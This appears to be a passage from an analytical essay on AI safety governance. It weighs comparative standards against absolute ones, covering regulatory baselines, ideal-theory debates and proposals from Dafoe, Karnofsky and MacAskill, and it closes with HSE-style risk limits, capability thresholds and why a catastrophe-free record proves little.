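European transport regulators have long used comparative rules. The French principle GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon", or "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A new railway signalling system, for example, would have to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

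The baseline in this comparison moves, but the permitted level of danger doesn't rise. Each new system must be no more dangerous than the one before it, so the twentieth can be no more dangerous than the first. When engineers build a safer system, it becomes part of the state of the art, and the requirement gets stricter. The rule can still fail if danger is measured poorly. If tests can't detect an increase of less than 5%, a series of small increases could get through.

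The US 510(k) route for medical devices has a looser test. A manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, which may itself have entered the market that way. Each device in such a chain can closely resemble its predecessor while the newest differs greatly from the oldest.

DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball in a metal cup, reached American patients through 510(k), after a chain of comparisons with older implants that went back decades. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The case shows that a device can pass a comparison with its predecessors without anyone establishing that it is safe in the body. It doesn't prove that 510(k) makes devices more dangerous overall, and a direct trial might also have missed a fault that took years to appear.

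The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a provision for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. "Safer" works like the French rule and "similarly safe" like the American one. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models, and it will not consider an update necessary if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. METR's (2025) template framework, drawn mainly from the code, gives the provision its own section, right after the one on deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

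Whether such a provision allows drift depends on the reference model. Suppose "similarly safe" allows up to 5% more risk. If every later model must be compared with one original model that passed a full assessment, the twentieth can be at most 5% more dangerous than the original. If each model may instead be compared with the one before it, the twentieth can be 2.65 times as dangerous as the original. The code also requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk, which could prevent this buildup if the criteria are strict enough.

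Comparisons with other companies' models are less settled. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing such comparisons for security when the other models are open, meaning anyone can download them. They think it is unclear whether a company may also use such comparisons for safety.

### Does a fixed baseline cure the drift?

With a fixed baseline, the increases no longer compound. If no release may take the risk more than 5% above its original level of 1%, the ceiling is 1.05%. The first release in the table reaches that ceiling, and the second, at about 1.10%, exceeds it.

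A fixed baseline with a fixed margin is an absolute target in form, because a release meets or fails it whatever the alternatives are. It is more practical than a limit such as 1.5% a year because people can check whether a new model has increased the risk without knowing the original risk. Fixing the baseline stops the risk from growing, but it does not show that the starting risk was acceptable. The ceiling would be 1.05% for a country that started from regime B and 2.1% for one that started from regime A, and a government with a limit of 1.5% would accept only the first.

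A limit on the risk each model adds also doesn't limit the combined risk from several companies. Suppose that each model may add at most 0.2 points to the risk in a world without AI, and ten companies each release a model that would add 0.15. All ten pass, but together they add about 1.5 points if their effects simply add up. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit the total or divide an allowance among the companies, and either way it would have to decide how large the total may be.

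Fixed baselines also become outdated. Testers will find it harder each year to recruit novices who work as people did in 2021, before AI tools became part of ordinary research. Defences also change, and a capability that would have been catastrophic in 2021 may do little damage once hospitals have better vaccines. A company therefore has a good reason to update the baseline, but each update can also leave out the risk that has built up since the last one.

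Some proposals move the baseline on purpose. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reproduces a post of 30 November 2026 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as people become more capable. Such a baseline is better than one that moves whenever a competitor behaves badly, because it is supposed to move only when people can cope with more. But people may become more capable by relying on AI, and then each generation of models would help raise the limit for the next.

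A defender of Sen could say that the drift comes from tolerating small increases in risk rather than from comparing options. Someone who ranks options approves a release only if the world is better with it than without it, counting benefits as well as risks. If all twenty releases meet that standard, the world after the last is better than the world before the first, even with 2.65 times the risk. Under the 5% test, a release only has to add little risk, so twenty approved releases can each make the world slightly worse and together make it much worse.

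The reply is right about a single developer who counts everything. It is less convincing when several developers take one another's behaviour as given, as the mine owners did. To see the harm, someone has to compare five careless mines with five careful ones, and no single owner can choose between those. A government can, so it has reason to compare whole regimes as well as single releases. That comparison doesn't need an absolute target either, as long as somebody tracks the total.

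Anthropic has begun to report overall risk as well as marginal risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company assesses both in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months under its 2026 policy. Readers can then see whether a series of small increases has become a large one. The ICML paper recommends that developers also be ready to reduce overall risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, which would require them to decide in advance what level is unacceptable.

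## Does gradual improvement need a destination?

Twenty AI releases can each add a little risk and together add a lot. Gradual improvement can fail too, because a country that accepts only changes that bring immediate gains may reach a point where every small change would make its regime worse, even though a much better but very different regime is possible. Several philosophers conclude that reformers need an ideal to aim at.

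### The ideal as a target

Rawls divided the study of justice into ideal and nonideal theory. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, assuming that nearly everyone follows its rules and that it has the wealth, education and political skills to sustain them. Nonideal theory covers less favourable conditions, including how to move from an unjust society towards the just one. *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View* (Carroll, 2016) quotes Rawls's claim that nonideal theory "lacks an objective, an aim" until somebody has identified the ideal. On this view, reformers take the ideal as their target and look for a route to it that is morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work.

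The philosopher John Simmons defended Rawls's view against Sen's mountain example in 2010. He argued that comparing two smaller peaks is decisive only if both lie on equally feasible paths to the highest one. A traveller bound for Everest who climbs the nearest hill has gained height but may have walked in the wrong direction. Simmons thinks starting on reform without an ideal is "simply to dive blind", but he allows the target to be imprecise at first. His travellers can head for the Himalayas and choose between Everest and K2 once they reach India, as long as they know roughly where the serious candidates are.

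Hinsch makes a similar objection with a hiking trail. The path to a summit sometimes goes down before it goes up again, so a hiker who refuses to lose height will stop at the first local peak, even though the summit is higher. He adds that "to advance justice" has two meanings. A reform can make a society more just now, or it can make a just society more likely later, and it may do one without the other. One of his examples is fixed quotas for minorities, which may violate fair procedure and still lead to a fairer society. Another is Lenin's opposition to campaigns for higher wages, because better-off workers would be less likely to revolt. Hinsch endorses neither policy, but he thinks a theory of justice would be seriously flawed if it ruled out such reasoning in principle.

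The White House accord probably makes the signatories' models a little safer than no promises would. Whether it also makes a binding law more likely is a separate empirical question. Legislators might copy its four layers of control into a statute, or they might decide that the companies have already dealt with the problem. Two people who both want a binding law could therefore disagree about whether to welcome the accord.

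### When is it worth getting worse first?

Suppose a country can move from regime J to K and from K to L, but not directly from J to L. Under J, companies run their own safety programmes, which work tolerably well. Under K, a new public agency has replaced those programmes but has hardly any experienced staff. Under L, the agency has the staff and experience it needs. An assessor gives J 5 points, K 4 and L 9, on a scale where equal differences matter equally.

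A reformer at J who accepts only immediate gains never moves, because the only available step leads down to K. But the reformer could judge the attempt as a whole, which ends at L with probability p and otherwise leaves the country at K. The attempt is worth an average of 9p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 5p points. Staying is worth 5, so the attempt is better if p is above 0.2.

This ignores the time the country spends at K. Staying at J earns 5 points a year, or a total of 100 over 20 years. If the country spends t years at K before the attempt succeeds or fails, its average total is 4t + (20 − t)(4 + 5p).

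| Years at K before the outcome | Chance of success the attempt needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 15 | 80% |

If the country needs 16 years or more at K, even certain success can't beat staying at J within the 20 years.

A temporary loss of safety is also harder to justify when it could become permanent. Suppose a country under regime B faces a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. It can reach regime C, where the risk is 0.1%, only by spending five years under regime A, where the risk is 2%. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 20 years is about 82% if it stays at B, 89% if the attempt works and 67% if it gets stuck at A. The attempt therefore improves the country's chances only if it has more than about a two in three chance of working.

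These calculations compare whole paths, so, as in Robeyns's example, they need a distant option that the country could reach, but not a perfect one. A regime worth 20 points that no country could ever adopt would not change the 20% threshold between J and L. If the country could reach a regime worth 12 points from J but not from L, however, the reformer would have to compare the route to that regime with the route to L.

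Simmons is therefore right that reformers should look beyond the next step, but Hinsch goes too far in concluding that we need an ideal to avoid getting stuck at the first local peak. A reformer can aim for L without knowing whether another regime is better. A follower of Rawls could answer that Rawls meant his ideal to be attainable, so the best reachable regime is the ideal. Even so, showing that L is better than J takes much less work than showing that L is the best regime any country could reach.

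Sen can accept all of this because his method lets him compare J with L directly. The reformer gets stuck by following a rule against temporary losses, and someone can compare regimes without adopting that rule.

### Who decides what counts as a small step?

Carroll calls a landscape with a single peak "Mount Fuji" and one with several "Mount Everest". On a Mount Fuji, a reformer who always moves uphill will reach the top. Carroll doubts that justice is like this and cites a calculation by the social scientist Scott Page. Fourteen houses of different quality can stand in a row in about 87 billion orders. For the row to have only one peak, the worst house must stand at one end, the next worst at one end of the remaining places, and so on, which leaves 2¹³, or 8,192, orders. A random order therefore has about a one in ten million chance of having a single peak.

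That figure is much too pessimistic for real regimes, because it assumes that the order is random. Assessors usually put similar regimes side by side, and similar regimes often have similar scores. But a few local peaks are still likely, and where they are depends on what the assessor counts as similar. An assessor who orders J, K and L by how much the law has to change gets the scores 5, 4, 9, so J is a local peak. One who gives them the same scores but orders them by how much expertise the overseers have gets K, J, L, with scores of 4, 5, 9, so J is not a local peak.

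The philosophers Gerald Gaus and Keith Hankins argue that disagreements of this kind create a dilemma for anyone who wants to aim at an ideal. As Carroll explains it, a person who judges societies needs principles of justice, a list of the features that matter, a way to score societies on those features, an ordering of societies by similarity, and a measure of the distance between them. People disagree about all five, and disagreement about distance tends to lead to disagreement about the rest. If theorists insist on one shared outlook, they may all settle on a society that is better than similar ones but not the best. If they allow many outlooks, someone is more likely to find the best society, but the others won't agree that it is the best.

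Carroll thinks the disagreement starts even earlier, with the assumptions behind the ideal. Rawls assumes that nearly everyone complies. The philosopher David Schmidtz objects that theorists can't put off the question of disobedience, because choosing a principle also means choosing the compliance problem that comes with it. A licensing regime might be ideal if every company honestly reported its training runs, but a poor choice if several hid them.

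In politics, reformers can sometimes avoid a temporary loss of safety. The country at J could fund the agency for three years before it takes over, and keep the companies' programmes running until then. It would pay for both systems during those years but would never have to live under K. Before asking people to accept a temporary loss, a reformer should check whether a differently written law could avoid it.

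### Pits instead of peaks

Schmidtz also objects to picturing justice as a mountain whose highest peak we should search for. He says the terrain's most noticeable features are pits to avoid, such as slavery and famine. A society can be outside these pits in many different places without being at a summit.

This picture suits AI oversight quite well, because people agree more readily about what would be a disaster than about what would be ideal. The edge of a pit serves as a minimum standard, and people near one know which way to move without having a destination. But knowing where the pits are doesn't settle every choice. If J, K and L all lie on safe ground, it gives the reformer no reason either to try for L or to stay. If K lies in a pit, the reformer should look for another route even if the attempt has a 90% chance of success.

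Reducing the risk of one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. In a 2018 research agenda, Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophe from advanced AI: robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, AI systems with goals that conflict with human values, and competition that gradually forces people to give up what they care about. He thinks that preventing dangerous development may require centralised control or extensive surveillance of AI projects, and that governing institutions must also resist totalitarian capture. Regime C, with its unaccountable world authority, has greatly reduced one risk but increased another. To choose between B and C, people need to compare how close each regime is to each catastrophe and how bad each catastrophe would be, but they don't need to know what an ideal regime would look like.

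### Can anyone judge a distant regime?

Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that we are worst at judging the arrangements furthest from our own. Officials who have run a voluntary reporting scheme can predict fairly well what a mandatory one would do, but nobody has experience of a world authority over computing or anything much like it. If the ideal is very different from the present, it is therefore the arrangement we are least able to recognise. Gaus (2018) later explained that his model deliberately leaves out much of what philosophers usually discuss, to show that the search for ideal justice is an optimisation problem in a complex system.

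Reformers then have to choose between a fairly certain gain nearby and a gamble on a distant goal. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes the options as "just go up" and a bet that later moral benefits will make up for clear, immediate losses. Its author once believed that justice required a stateless society and used that ideal to guide his politics. He now regards pure political ideals as predictions based on guesswork.

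Uncertainty alone doesn't count against the distant option. If L is equally likely to be worth 6 or 12 points, its average is still 9 and the attempt still needs a 20% chance of success. But reformers who pick whichever distant regime looks best will tend to overestimate its value. Suppose ten distant regimes are each worth 6 points, and an assessor's estimates are wrong by anything up to 3 points in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8.5 on average. A reformer who relies on it will think a move through K needs only a 22% chance of success, when it needs 50%. For ten nearby regimes also worth 6 points each, with errors of at most half a point, the highest estimate would average only about 6.4.

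Gaus's argument is a good reason to give a lower rating to a distant regime that looks excellent in theory, and to prefer routes on which reformers can learn as they go and turn back. It is a weaker reason to keep the current regime, especially with AI, because it depends on people understanding their present arrangements better than distant ones. A regime built for the models of 2026 may have to govern much more capable models in 2028, and a country would then face unfamiliar conditions even if it kept the same rules.

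### Do ideals add any information?

Wiens (2015), in *Against Ideal Guidance*, goes further than Gaus and claims that political ideals do not help us at all to understand which principles to satisfy in unjust conditions. He rejects using ideals either as distant targets or to help choose the criteria for intermediate reforms.

His argument depends on how a theorist arrives at an ideal. The theorist starts with a way of ranking arrangements, imagines favourable conditions in which everyone complies, and calls the arrangement that ranks highest in those conditions the ideal. To find out what to do in a country where companies break the rules, the theorist can rank that country's options in the same way. Knowing which arrangement would rank highest under better conditions adds nothing. The result with regimes D and E was similar, since two assessors with different ideals but the same weights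 agreed about which regime was better.

The argument works when the ranking is already complete. Eva Erman and Niklas Möller objected that we may not know which feasible option is best until we have a theory, and that work on an ideal might help us develop that theory. In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again* (2023), Wiens conceded that their criticisms were largely correct and narrowed his claim to say that ideals are uninformative for some purposes but may be informative for others. In a 2025 book, he still denies that models of ideal societies show us where to go, but he thinks they can help us interpret the concepts we use. This position is compatible with Estlund's suggestion that absolute judgements help people work out the harder comparisons.

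Jubb (2016) argues in *Norms, Evaluations, and Ideal and Nonideal Theory* that the two sides want different things from a theory. Evaluations rank states of affairs, while norms tell people what they must or must not do. Sen wants a ranking that shows how to make the world better, and anyone who wants only that will find an ideal useless. Rawls's ideal describes people who meet their obligations to one another, and Jubb argues that this ideal makes sense for theorists who think politics is about such constraints.

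Suppose the move from J to L requires the government to seize companies' computers without legal basis. Someone who ranks outcomes will deduct points for the seizure but may still recommend the move. Someone who holds that governments must never act outside the law will reject the move, however highly L scores. They may find it useful to describe a society where every government keeps to the law, because the description shows what the rule requires. But the description only limits the routes a reformer may take and doesn't identify which regime to aim for.

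### The theorem of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 why it can be a mistake to build an ideal one piece at a time. Suppose the best possible economy must meet several conditions, but one of them cannot be met. They proved that the next best economy generally departs from the others too, and that meeting more of the conditions is not even likely to be an improvement.

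Suppose, for example, that a monopolist's factory pollutes a river. The best economy would have both competition between producers and a charge for pollution. Counting the harm to the river, the best output is 80 tonnes a year, but the monopolist produces only 70 to keep the price high. If the government breaks up the monopoly but cannot charge for pollution, competing firms will produce 140 tonnes. The economy then meets one of the two conditions instead of neither, but its output is 60 tonnes from the best level instead of 10.

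The same is true of the oversight regime that protects companies from lawsuits but has incompetent inspectors, since legal protection and competent inspection each made the other valuable in the ideal regime. The theorem gives reformers a reason to be wary of checklists of good practices like the one SaferAI used to score companies. If a company starts to publish the weaknesses its testers find, its framework scores higher on a checklist that rewards openness, but the risk goes up if nobody can fix those weaknesses before attackers read about them.

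Hinsch warns against applying the theorem to Sen's argument about ideals. The "optimum conditions" in the theorem are causes of a good result, such as free trade or a particular tax. In arguments about justice, people often use similar words for the features that make a result good, such as liberty. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof covers only the causes, so it doesn't imply that making a regime safer could make it worse if everything else that matters stayed the same. Hinsch suspects that some philosophers who cite the theorem have missed this difference.

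The warning matters in practice because "safety" can refer to causes of a good regime, such as independent audits, or to part of what makes a regime good, such as a lower chance of catastrophe. Whether an audit helps depends on what else a country has, so a reformer can't assume that each new institution from an ideal blueprint will reduce risk. A reformer can safely move towards lower risk itself, provided that nothing else of value gets worse.

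### Dafoe's ideal governance

AI governance researchers have also proposed destinations. Dafoe's agenda divides the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and what he calls "AI ideal governance". The last part concerns what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, including who would decide, by what voting rules and under what constitution. He describes it as the least developed part of the agenda.

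Dafoe gives several reasons for the work. People can steer better if they know what they are trying to achieve. Many problems of governing an AI company today, such as how to assure outsiders that its leaders serve a common good, will recur on a larger scale in an international coalition. Some commitments are also easier to make early, so countries might agree to share future wealth from AI now, while none of them knows which will end up rich.

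His most distinctive reason is that an appealing and realistic vision could guide rivals out of a race. The example of the reformer at J leaves out this benefit because the reformer chooses alone. Suppose two countries each get 5 points under their present rules and 9 if both adopt a strict joint regime, but a country that adopts it alone gets 3 because its rival pulls ahead. If q is the chance that the other country will join, joining is worth 9q + 3(1 − q), which is more than 5 only when q is above one third. A vision that both countries find appealing could raise q above that level.

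The beacon doesn't have to be the best possible regime. If another joint regime would give each country 10 points but half the officials distrusted it, the one worth 9 would be the better beacon. A common destination is valuable mostly because it is shared, and arguing over which regime is best could lower q.

Of the proposals for AI, Dafoe's is the closest to an ideal, since he wants researchers to identify ideal models of global governance. Unlike the perfect society that Sen criticises, these models must be politically stable and acceptable to powerful parties. Dafoe also asks for principles that can "learn with us", because people are still finding out what they value. He doesn't expect a simple solution soon, and suggests that in the meantime a clear picture of the benefits of cooperation might be enough to motivate it, though such a picture isn't an ideal because it describes no institutions.

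### Karnofsky's search for new options

*Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)* (Karnofsky, 2022) is about what system people should set up if they could start from scratch. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He wants to generate options that hardly anybody has tried, not compare existing presidential and parliamentary systems.

Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot. For example, a thousand randomly chosen Americans might spend several months studying the candidates and then elect the president. Under a periodic reset, voters choose a new constitution every so many years from the ten drafts with the most signatures. In proportional decision-making, members who hold 20% of the votes control 20% of the budget, instead of losing everything to a majority.

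AI companies are Karnofsky's most immediate case. An ordinary company answers to its shareholders, which seems wrong to him when the company's decisions could change the world. A non-profit board answers to nobody in particular, and founders who keep most of the votes are close to dictators. Giving everyone in the world a vote would be a poor fit for a small, little-known company. Karnofsky had talked with the heads of more than three organisations who were struggling with this choice, and he wished he could send them to an expert on the alternatives.

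Karnofsky hopes for an expert in "ideal governance" who would explain the pros and cons of each option and help an organisation choose a system that suits it. This is the kind of comparison Sen recommends, and despite the name it involves no ideal. Karnofsky's approach adds options to the list, which can help a reformer leave a local peak as effectively as an ideal can, because someone has to think of L before anyone can plan a route to it. It also doesn't require much confidence about distant societies, since a company or a club can try an unusual voting rule on a small scale.

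Karnofsky also argues that thinking ahead matters because changes to a system have to follow its existing rules, and redesign gets harder as more people acquire a stake in it. Five founders can adopt a new company constitution in an afternoon, but the same change may require a long and expensive fight once the company has thousands of shareholders.

### MacAskill's waypoint

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an explicitly temporary destination called viatopia. It is an intermediate state in which society is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life, and to higher ground from which lost travellers can survey the terrain.

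MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the perfect society is and aim at it. But earlier generations' utopias now look dreadful, and he expects our descendants to think the same of ours. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without an overall vision. He thinks this will fail during a transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together and people will have to decide which to tackle first.

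He describes the waypoint using Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a society might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. His list, which he calls provisional, also includes conditions that help a society steer, such as keeping many futures open, encouraging people to reflect on their values and letting better arguments win over time.

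Keeping futures open is valuable only if people are likely to choose well among them. Suppose one waypoint leads for certain to a future worth 7 points, while another leaves open four futures worth 10, 8, 2 and 1. A society that chooses at random among the four gets 5.25 on average, which is worse than the certain 7. If it picks the best future with probability r and otherwise chooses at random, the open waypoint is better only when r is above about 37%. So MacAskill's proposal needs its conditions about reflection and argument as well as open options.

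Viatopia is not an ideal in Sen's sense, because MacAskill expects people to improve on it and doesn't describe the best society. It is still an absolute target, since a society either is or isn't on track for a near-best future, regardless of how it compares with others. An assessor probably couldn't check this, because doing so requires some idea of which futures are near-best and what leads to them, and Gaus argues that people make those judgements worst. The individual goods on the list are easier to use. An assessor can rank two regimes by which has the lower catastrophic risk or leaves more decisions reversible, without knowing whether either qualifies as viatopia.

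The goods also conflict. Forethought's essay raises the question of whether we should accelerate AI to cure diseases and create abundance, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. MacAskill objects that protopians can't answer this, but his own list includes both abundance and low catastrophic risk, so anyone choosing between a fast regime and a slow one still has to decide how much abundance to give up for a given reduction in risk.

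## Where do absolute safety limits come from, and can they be checked?

MacAskill wants society to reach a state with very low catastrophic risk, but a government that sets a limit on that risk has to decide how low it should be. Safety regulators in other industries have set such limits for decades, usually based on risks that people already live with. They can check many of these limits against yearly death counts, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes.

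### Britain's tolerability limits

In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. Tolerability is still central to the decisions of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

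HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People accept a risk if they are content to leave it roughly as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it and expect it to fall further where possible. In 2001 HSE set out the same approach for hazards in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, with these boundaries for one person's yearly risk of death:

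| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if kept as low as reasonably practicable | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

Under the duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, an employer within the limit must still make improvements unless their cost is grossly out of proportion to their benefit. Suppose 100 factory workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 5,000, and new machine guards would halve it. The guards would prevent 0.01 deaths a year on average. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the guards are worth £10,000 a year. An employer couldn't refuse them just because they cost £12,000 a year.

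HSE calls its limits guidelines and allows exceptions to them. It also sometimes acts on risks that are far below them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license companies that run adventure activities. Few people had died in such activities before, but the public expected a very high standard of care from organisations that look after children.

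### How comparisons produced the numbers

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks British workers already tolerated. A yearly risk of dying of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of them ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE then decided that a member of the public should face at most a tenth of that from any single plant, or 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The boundary of 1 in a million is about the risk of being electrocuted at home.

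For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE looked at two other projects. Safety improvements at the industrial sites on Canvey Island had cut the yearly chance of a major accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded that where society has little choice about a major risk, it demands a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000 and, if possible, below 1 in 5,000.

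The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the comparison part of the standard. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people near a plant, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The Commission put the yearly risk of accidental death in the United States at about 5 in 10,000, so the goal for accidents is a risk of no more than about 1 in 2 million a year.

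These standards are all absolute in form, but regulators derived each one by comparison. They did not start from a description of a perfectly safe society, which fits Sen's view of how people reason. Comparison alone did not settle the numbers, because regulators also had to judge which familiar risks were relevant. HSE's list of such risks runs from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend, at 1 in 100 a year, to lightning, at 1 in 10 million. If HSE had decided that a nuclear plant should be no more dangerous than lightning, the limit for the public would be a thousand times stricter.

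A limit derived this way also depends on the risks people have got used to. If British mines had been ten times deadlier in the 1980s, 1 in 100 might have looked tolerable. For the same reason, Estlund objected to basing the line between just and unjust on common practice. The American goals can loosen without anyone revising them, because they are fractions of other risks. If other accidents became twice as common, a reactor could become twice as dangerous and still meet the goal.

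### What the limits imply for the three invented regimes

Suppose a catastrophe under regime A, B or C would kill one million of the world's eight billion people, chosen at random.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One person's yearly risk of death | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 8 million |

All three regimes are tolerable by HSE's limit for individual members of the public, and C is broadly acceptable. But HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents. It considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if the site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 50 or more people. A's annual risk is 100 times that limit, B's is 50 times and C's is five times, and the catastrophe in the example kills 20,000 times as many people.

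If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would equal the chance of the catastrophe, and all three regimes would fail the individual limit too. A government that borrows a limit from another industry must therefore decide whether to count the danger to each person or the size of the disaster. HSE warns that its criterion for large accidents applies directly only to major industrial sites, and may not suit even dam failures. For AI, a limit on individual risk alone seems clearly inadequate, because it would permit a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people.

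### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, drew on other industries to propose numerical limits of this kind for AI. They observed that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds. Companies that had said which models would be too risky to release had described what the models could do, not how likely they were to cause harm. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds and use them to choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk were still unreliable. They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

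Suppose a regulator sets a risk threshold that allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly engineered epidemic, and experts expect ten groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 100,000. Testers can't measure such a small change, so the company sets a capability threshold they can test, such as whether novices who use the model can complete a difficult laboratory procedure. If 100 groups would try instead of ten, a model that only just stays within the capability threshold adds ten times the permitted risk, even though its test results are the same.

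Radiation protection has long used a stand-in like this. Inspectors measure a worker's dose, in millisieverts (mSv), because they can't observe the worker's risk of cancer. According to King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*, scientists expected a dose of 50 mSv in a year to give about one worker in 1,600 a fatal cancer. That was below the tolerable risk of 1 in 1,000, so Britain's 1985 regulations made 50 mSv the limit. Scientists later revised their estimates upward, and by 1992 HSE put the risk from 1 mSv at about 1 in 20,000, which implies 1 in 400 for 50 mSv and 1 in 1,000 for 20 mSv. New regulations cut the limit to 20 mSv from January 2000, ministers told Parliament (Hansard, 2002). The tolerable risk had not changed, but by the revised estimates the old limit had allowed more than twice that risk.

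A capability threshold can be wrong in the same way, and AI companies will find the error harder to notice. Radiation scientists could study people who had received known doses and later developed cancer, but there is no similar record of how many deaths follow when a model becomes able to help novices with laboratory work.

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes two steps in companies' frameworks. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company examines the danger more closely and adds safeguards. It then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training. Companies mostly describe the standard for this decision in words rather than numbers. OpenAI, for example, asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and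 two people could answer differently given the same evidence.

The EU's code of practice requires signatories to set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk and to justify treating the remaining risk as acceptable. The criteria normally use measurable tiers of model capability, and signatories may add estimates of risk. The code does not specify what probability of disaster is too high.

| Standard | Who sets it | Grounds |
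|---|---|---|
| HSE's limits | a public regulator, after inquiries and public comment | risks that workers and the public already face |
| US nuclear safety goals | a public regulator | a fraction of other accident and cancer risks |
| Thresholds in company frameworks | each company | threat scenarios, expert advice and tests |
| Acceptance criteria under the EU code | each company, subject to EU oversight | the company's own justification |

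According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), companies set their own limits because there is no universal standard of acceptable risk. There is also no agreed definition of the disaster that a limit should cover. The rubric defines a catastrophe as an event that causes 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a threshold it describes as somewhat arbitrary, while some US state bills start at 50 deaths. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow very different levels of risk under the two definitions.

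HSE held that the people who bear a risk should have the final say on whether it is tolerable, informed by the best technical advice available. The Frontier Model Forum agrees in principle that deciding what balance of risks and benefits is acceptable requires public debate and suitable governance, but for now its members do much of the deciding themselves. A law could change that without setting a numerical limit on risk. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety rules.

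### Why a clean record proves so little

HSE can compare its limits with the number of people who die at work. In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 was killed. But an average risk depends on who is counted. For that reason, HSE rejected as a regulatory standard the limit suggested by Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into the Hinkley Point nuclear power station. He suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant should be no more than 1 in 5,000. If 50 workers each face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the plant adds 450 office staff who face almost none, the average falls to about 1 in 10,000 although nobody is safer.

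The record so far contains no AI catastrophes to count. Suppose each year independently has a probability p of a catastrophe. The chance of n years without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often calculate a 95% upper bound on p, which is the value that would make such a record only 5% likely. Any larger p would make it even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n when n is large.

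| Limit on yearly risk | Catastrophe-free years needed to show that a regime meets it |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | about 200 |
| 0.5% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Ten years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of about 26% on the annual risk. Confirming Regime C's 0.1% would take about 3,000 years, or 30 years if 100 countries adopted the same regime. But those countries would not provide independent evidence, since they would use many of the same models and one catastrophe could affect them all. The models would also change many times in 30 years, and a safe decade with weak models is little evidence that stronger models would be safe in the next decade.

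The true risk may be much lower than its upper bound and could even be zero, as the Open University explains in its course material on risk. A regime that can't prove it meets a limit of 0.1% may still meet it easily. HSE tells assessors not to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, although it allows that a long and thorough search that finds nothing can be some indication that the risk is absent.

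Counting catastrophes would not be a practical way to compare regimes either. Even if B's yearly risk were known to be 1%, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe under C to show that C's risk was lower. But some comparisons can be made without estimating the risk of either regime. If a country keeps all of B's rules and adds a tested power to shut models down, an assessor can be fairly sure that the new regime is safer. There is no similarly easy way to show that the new regime's risk is below 0.1%.

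### Safety cases

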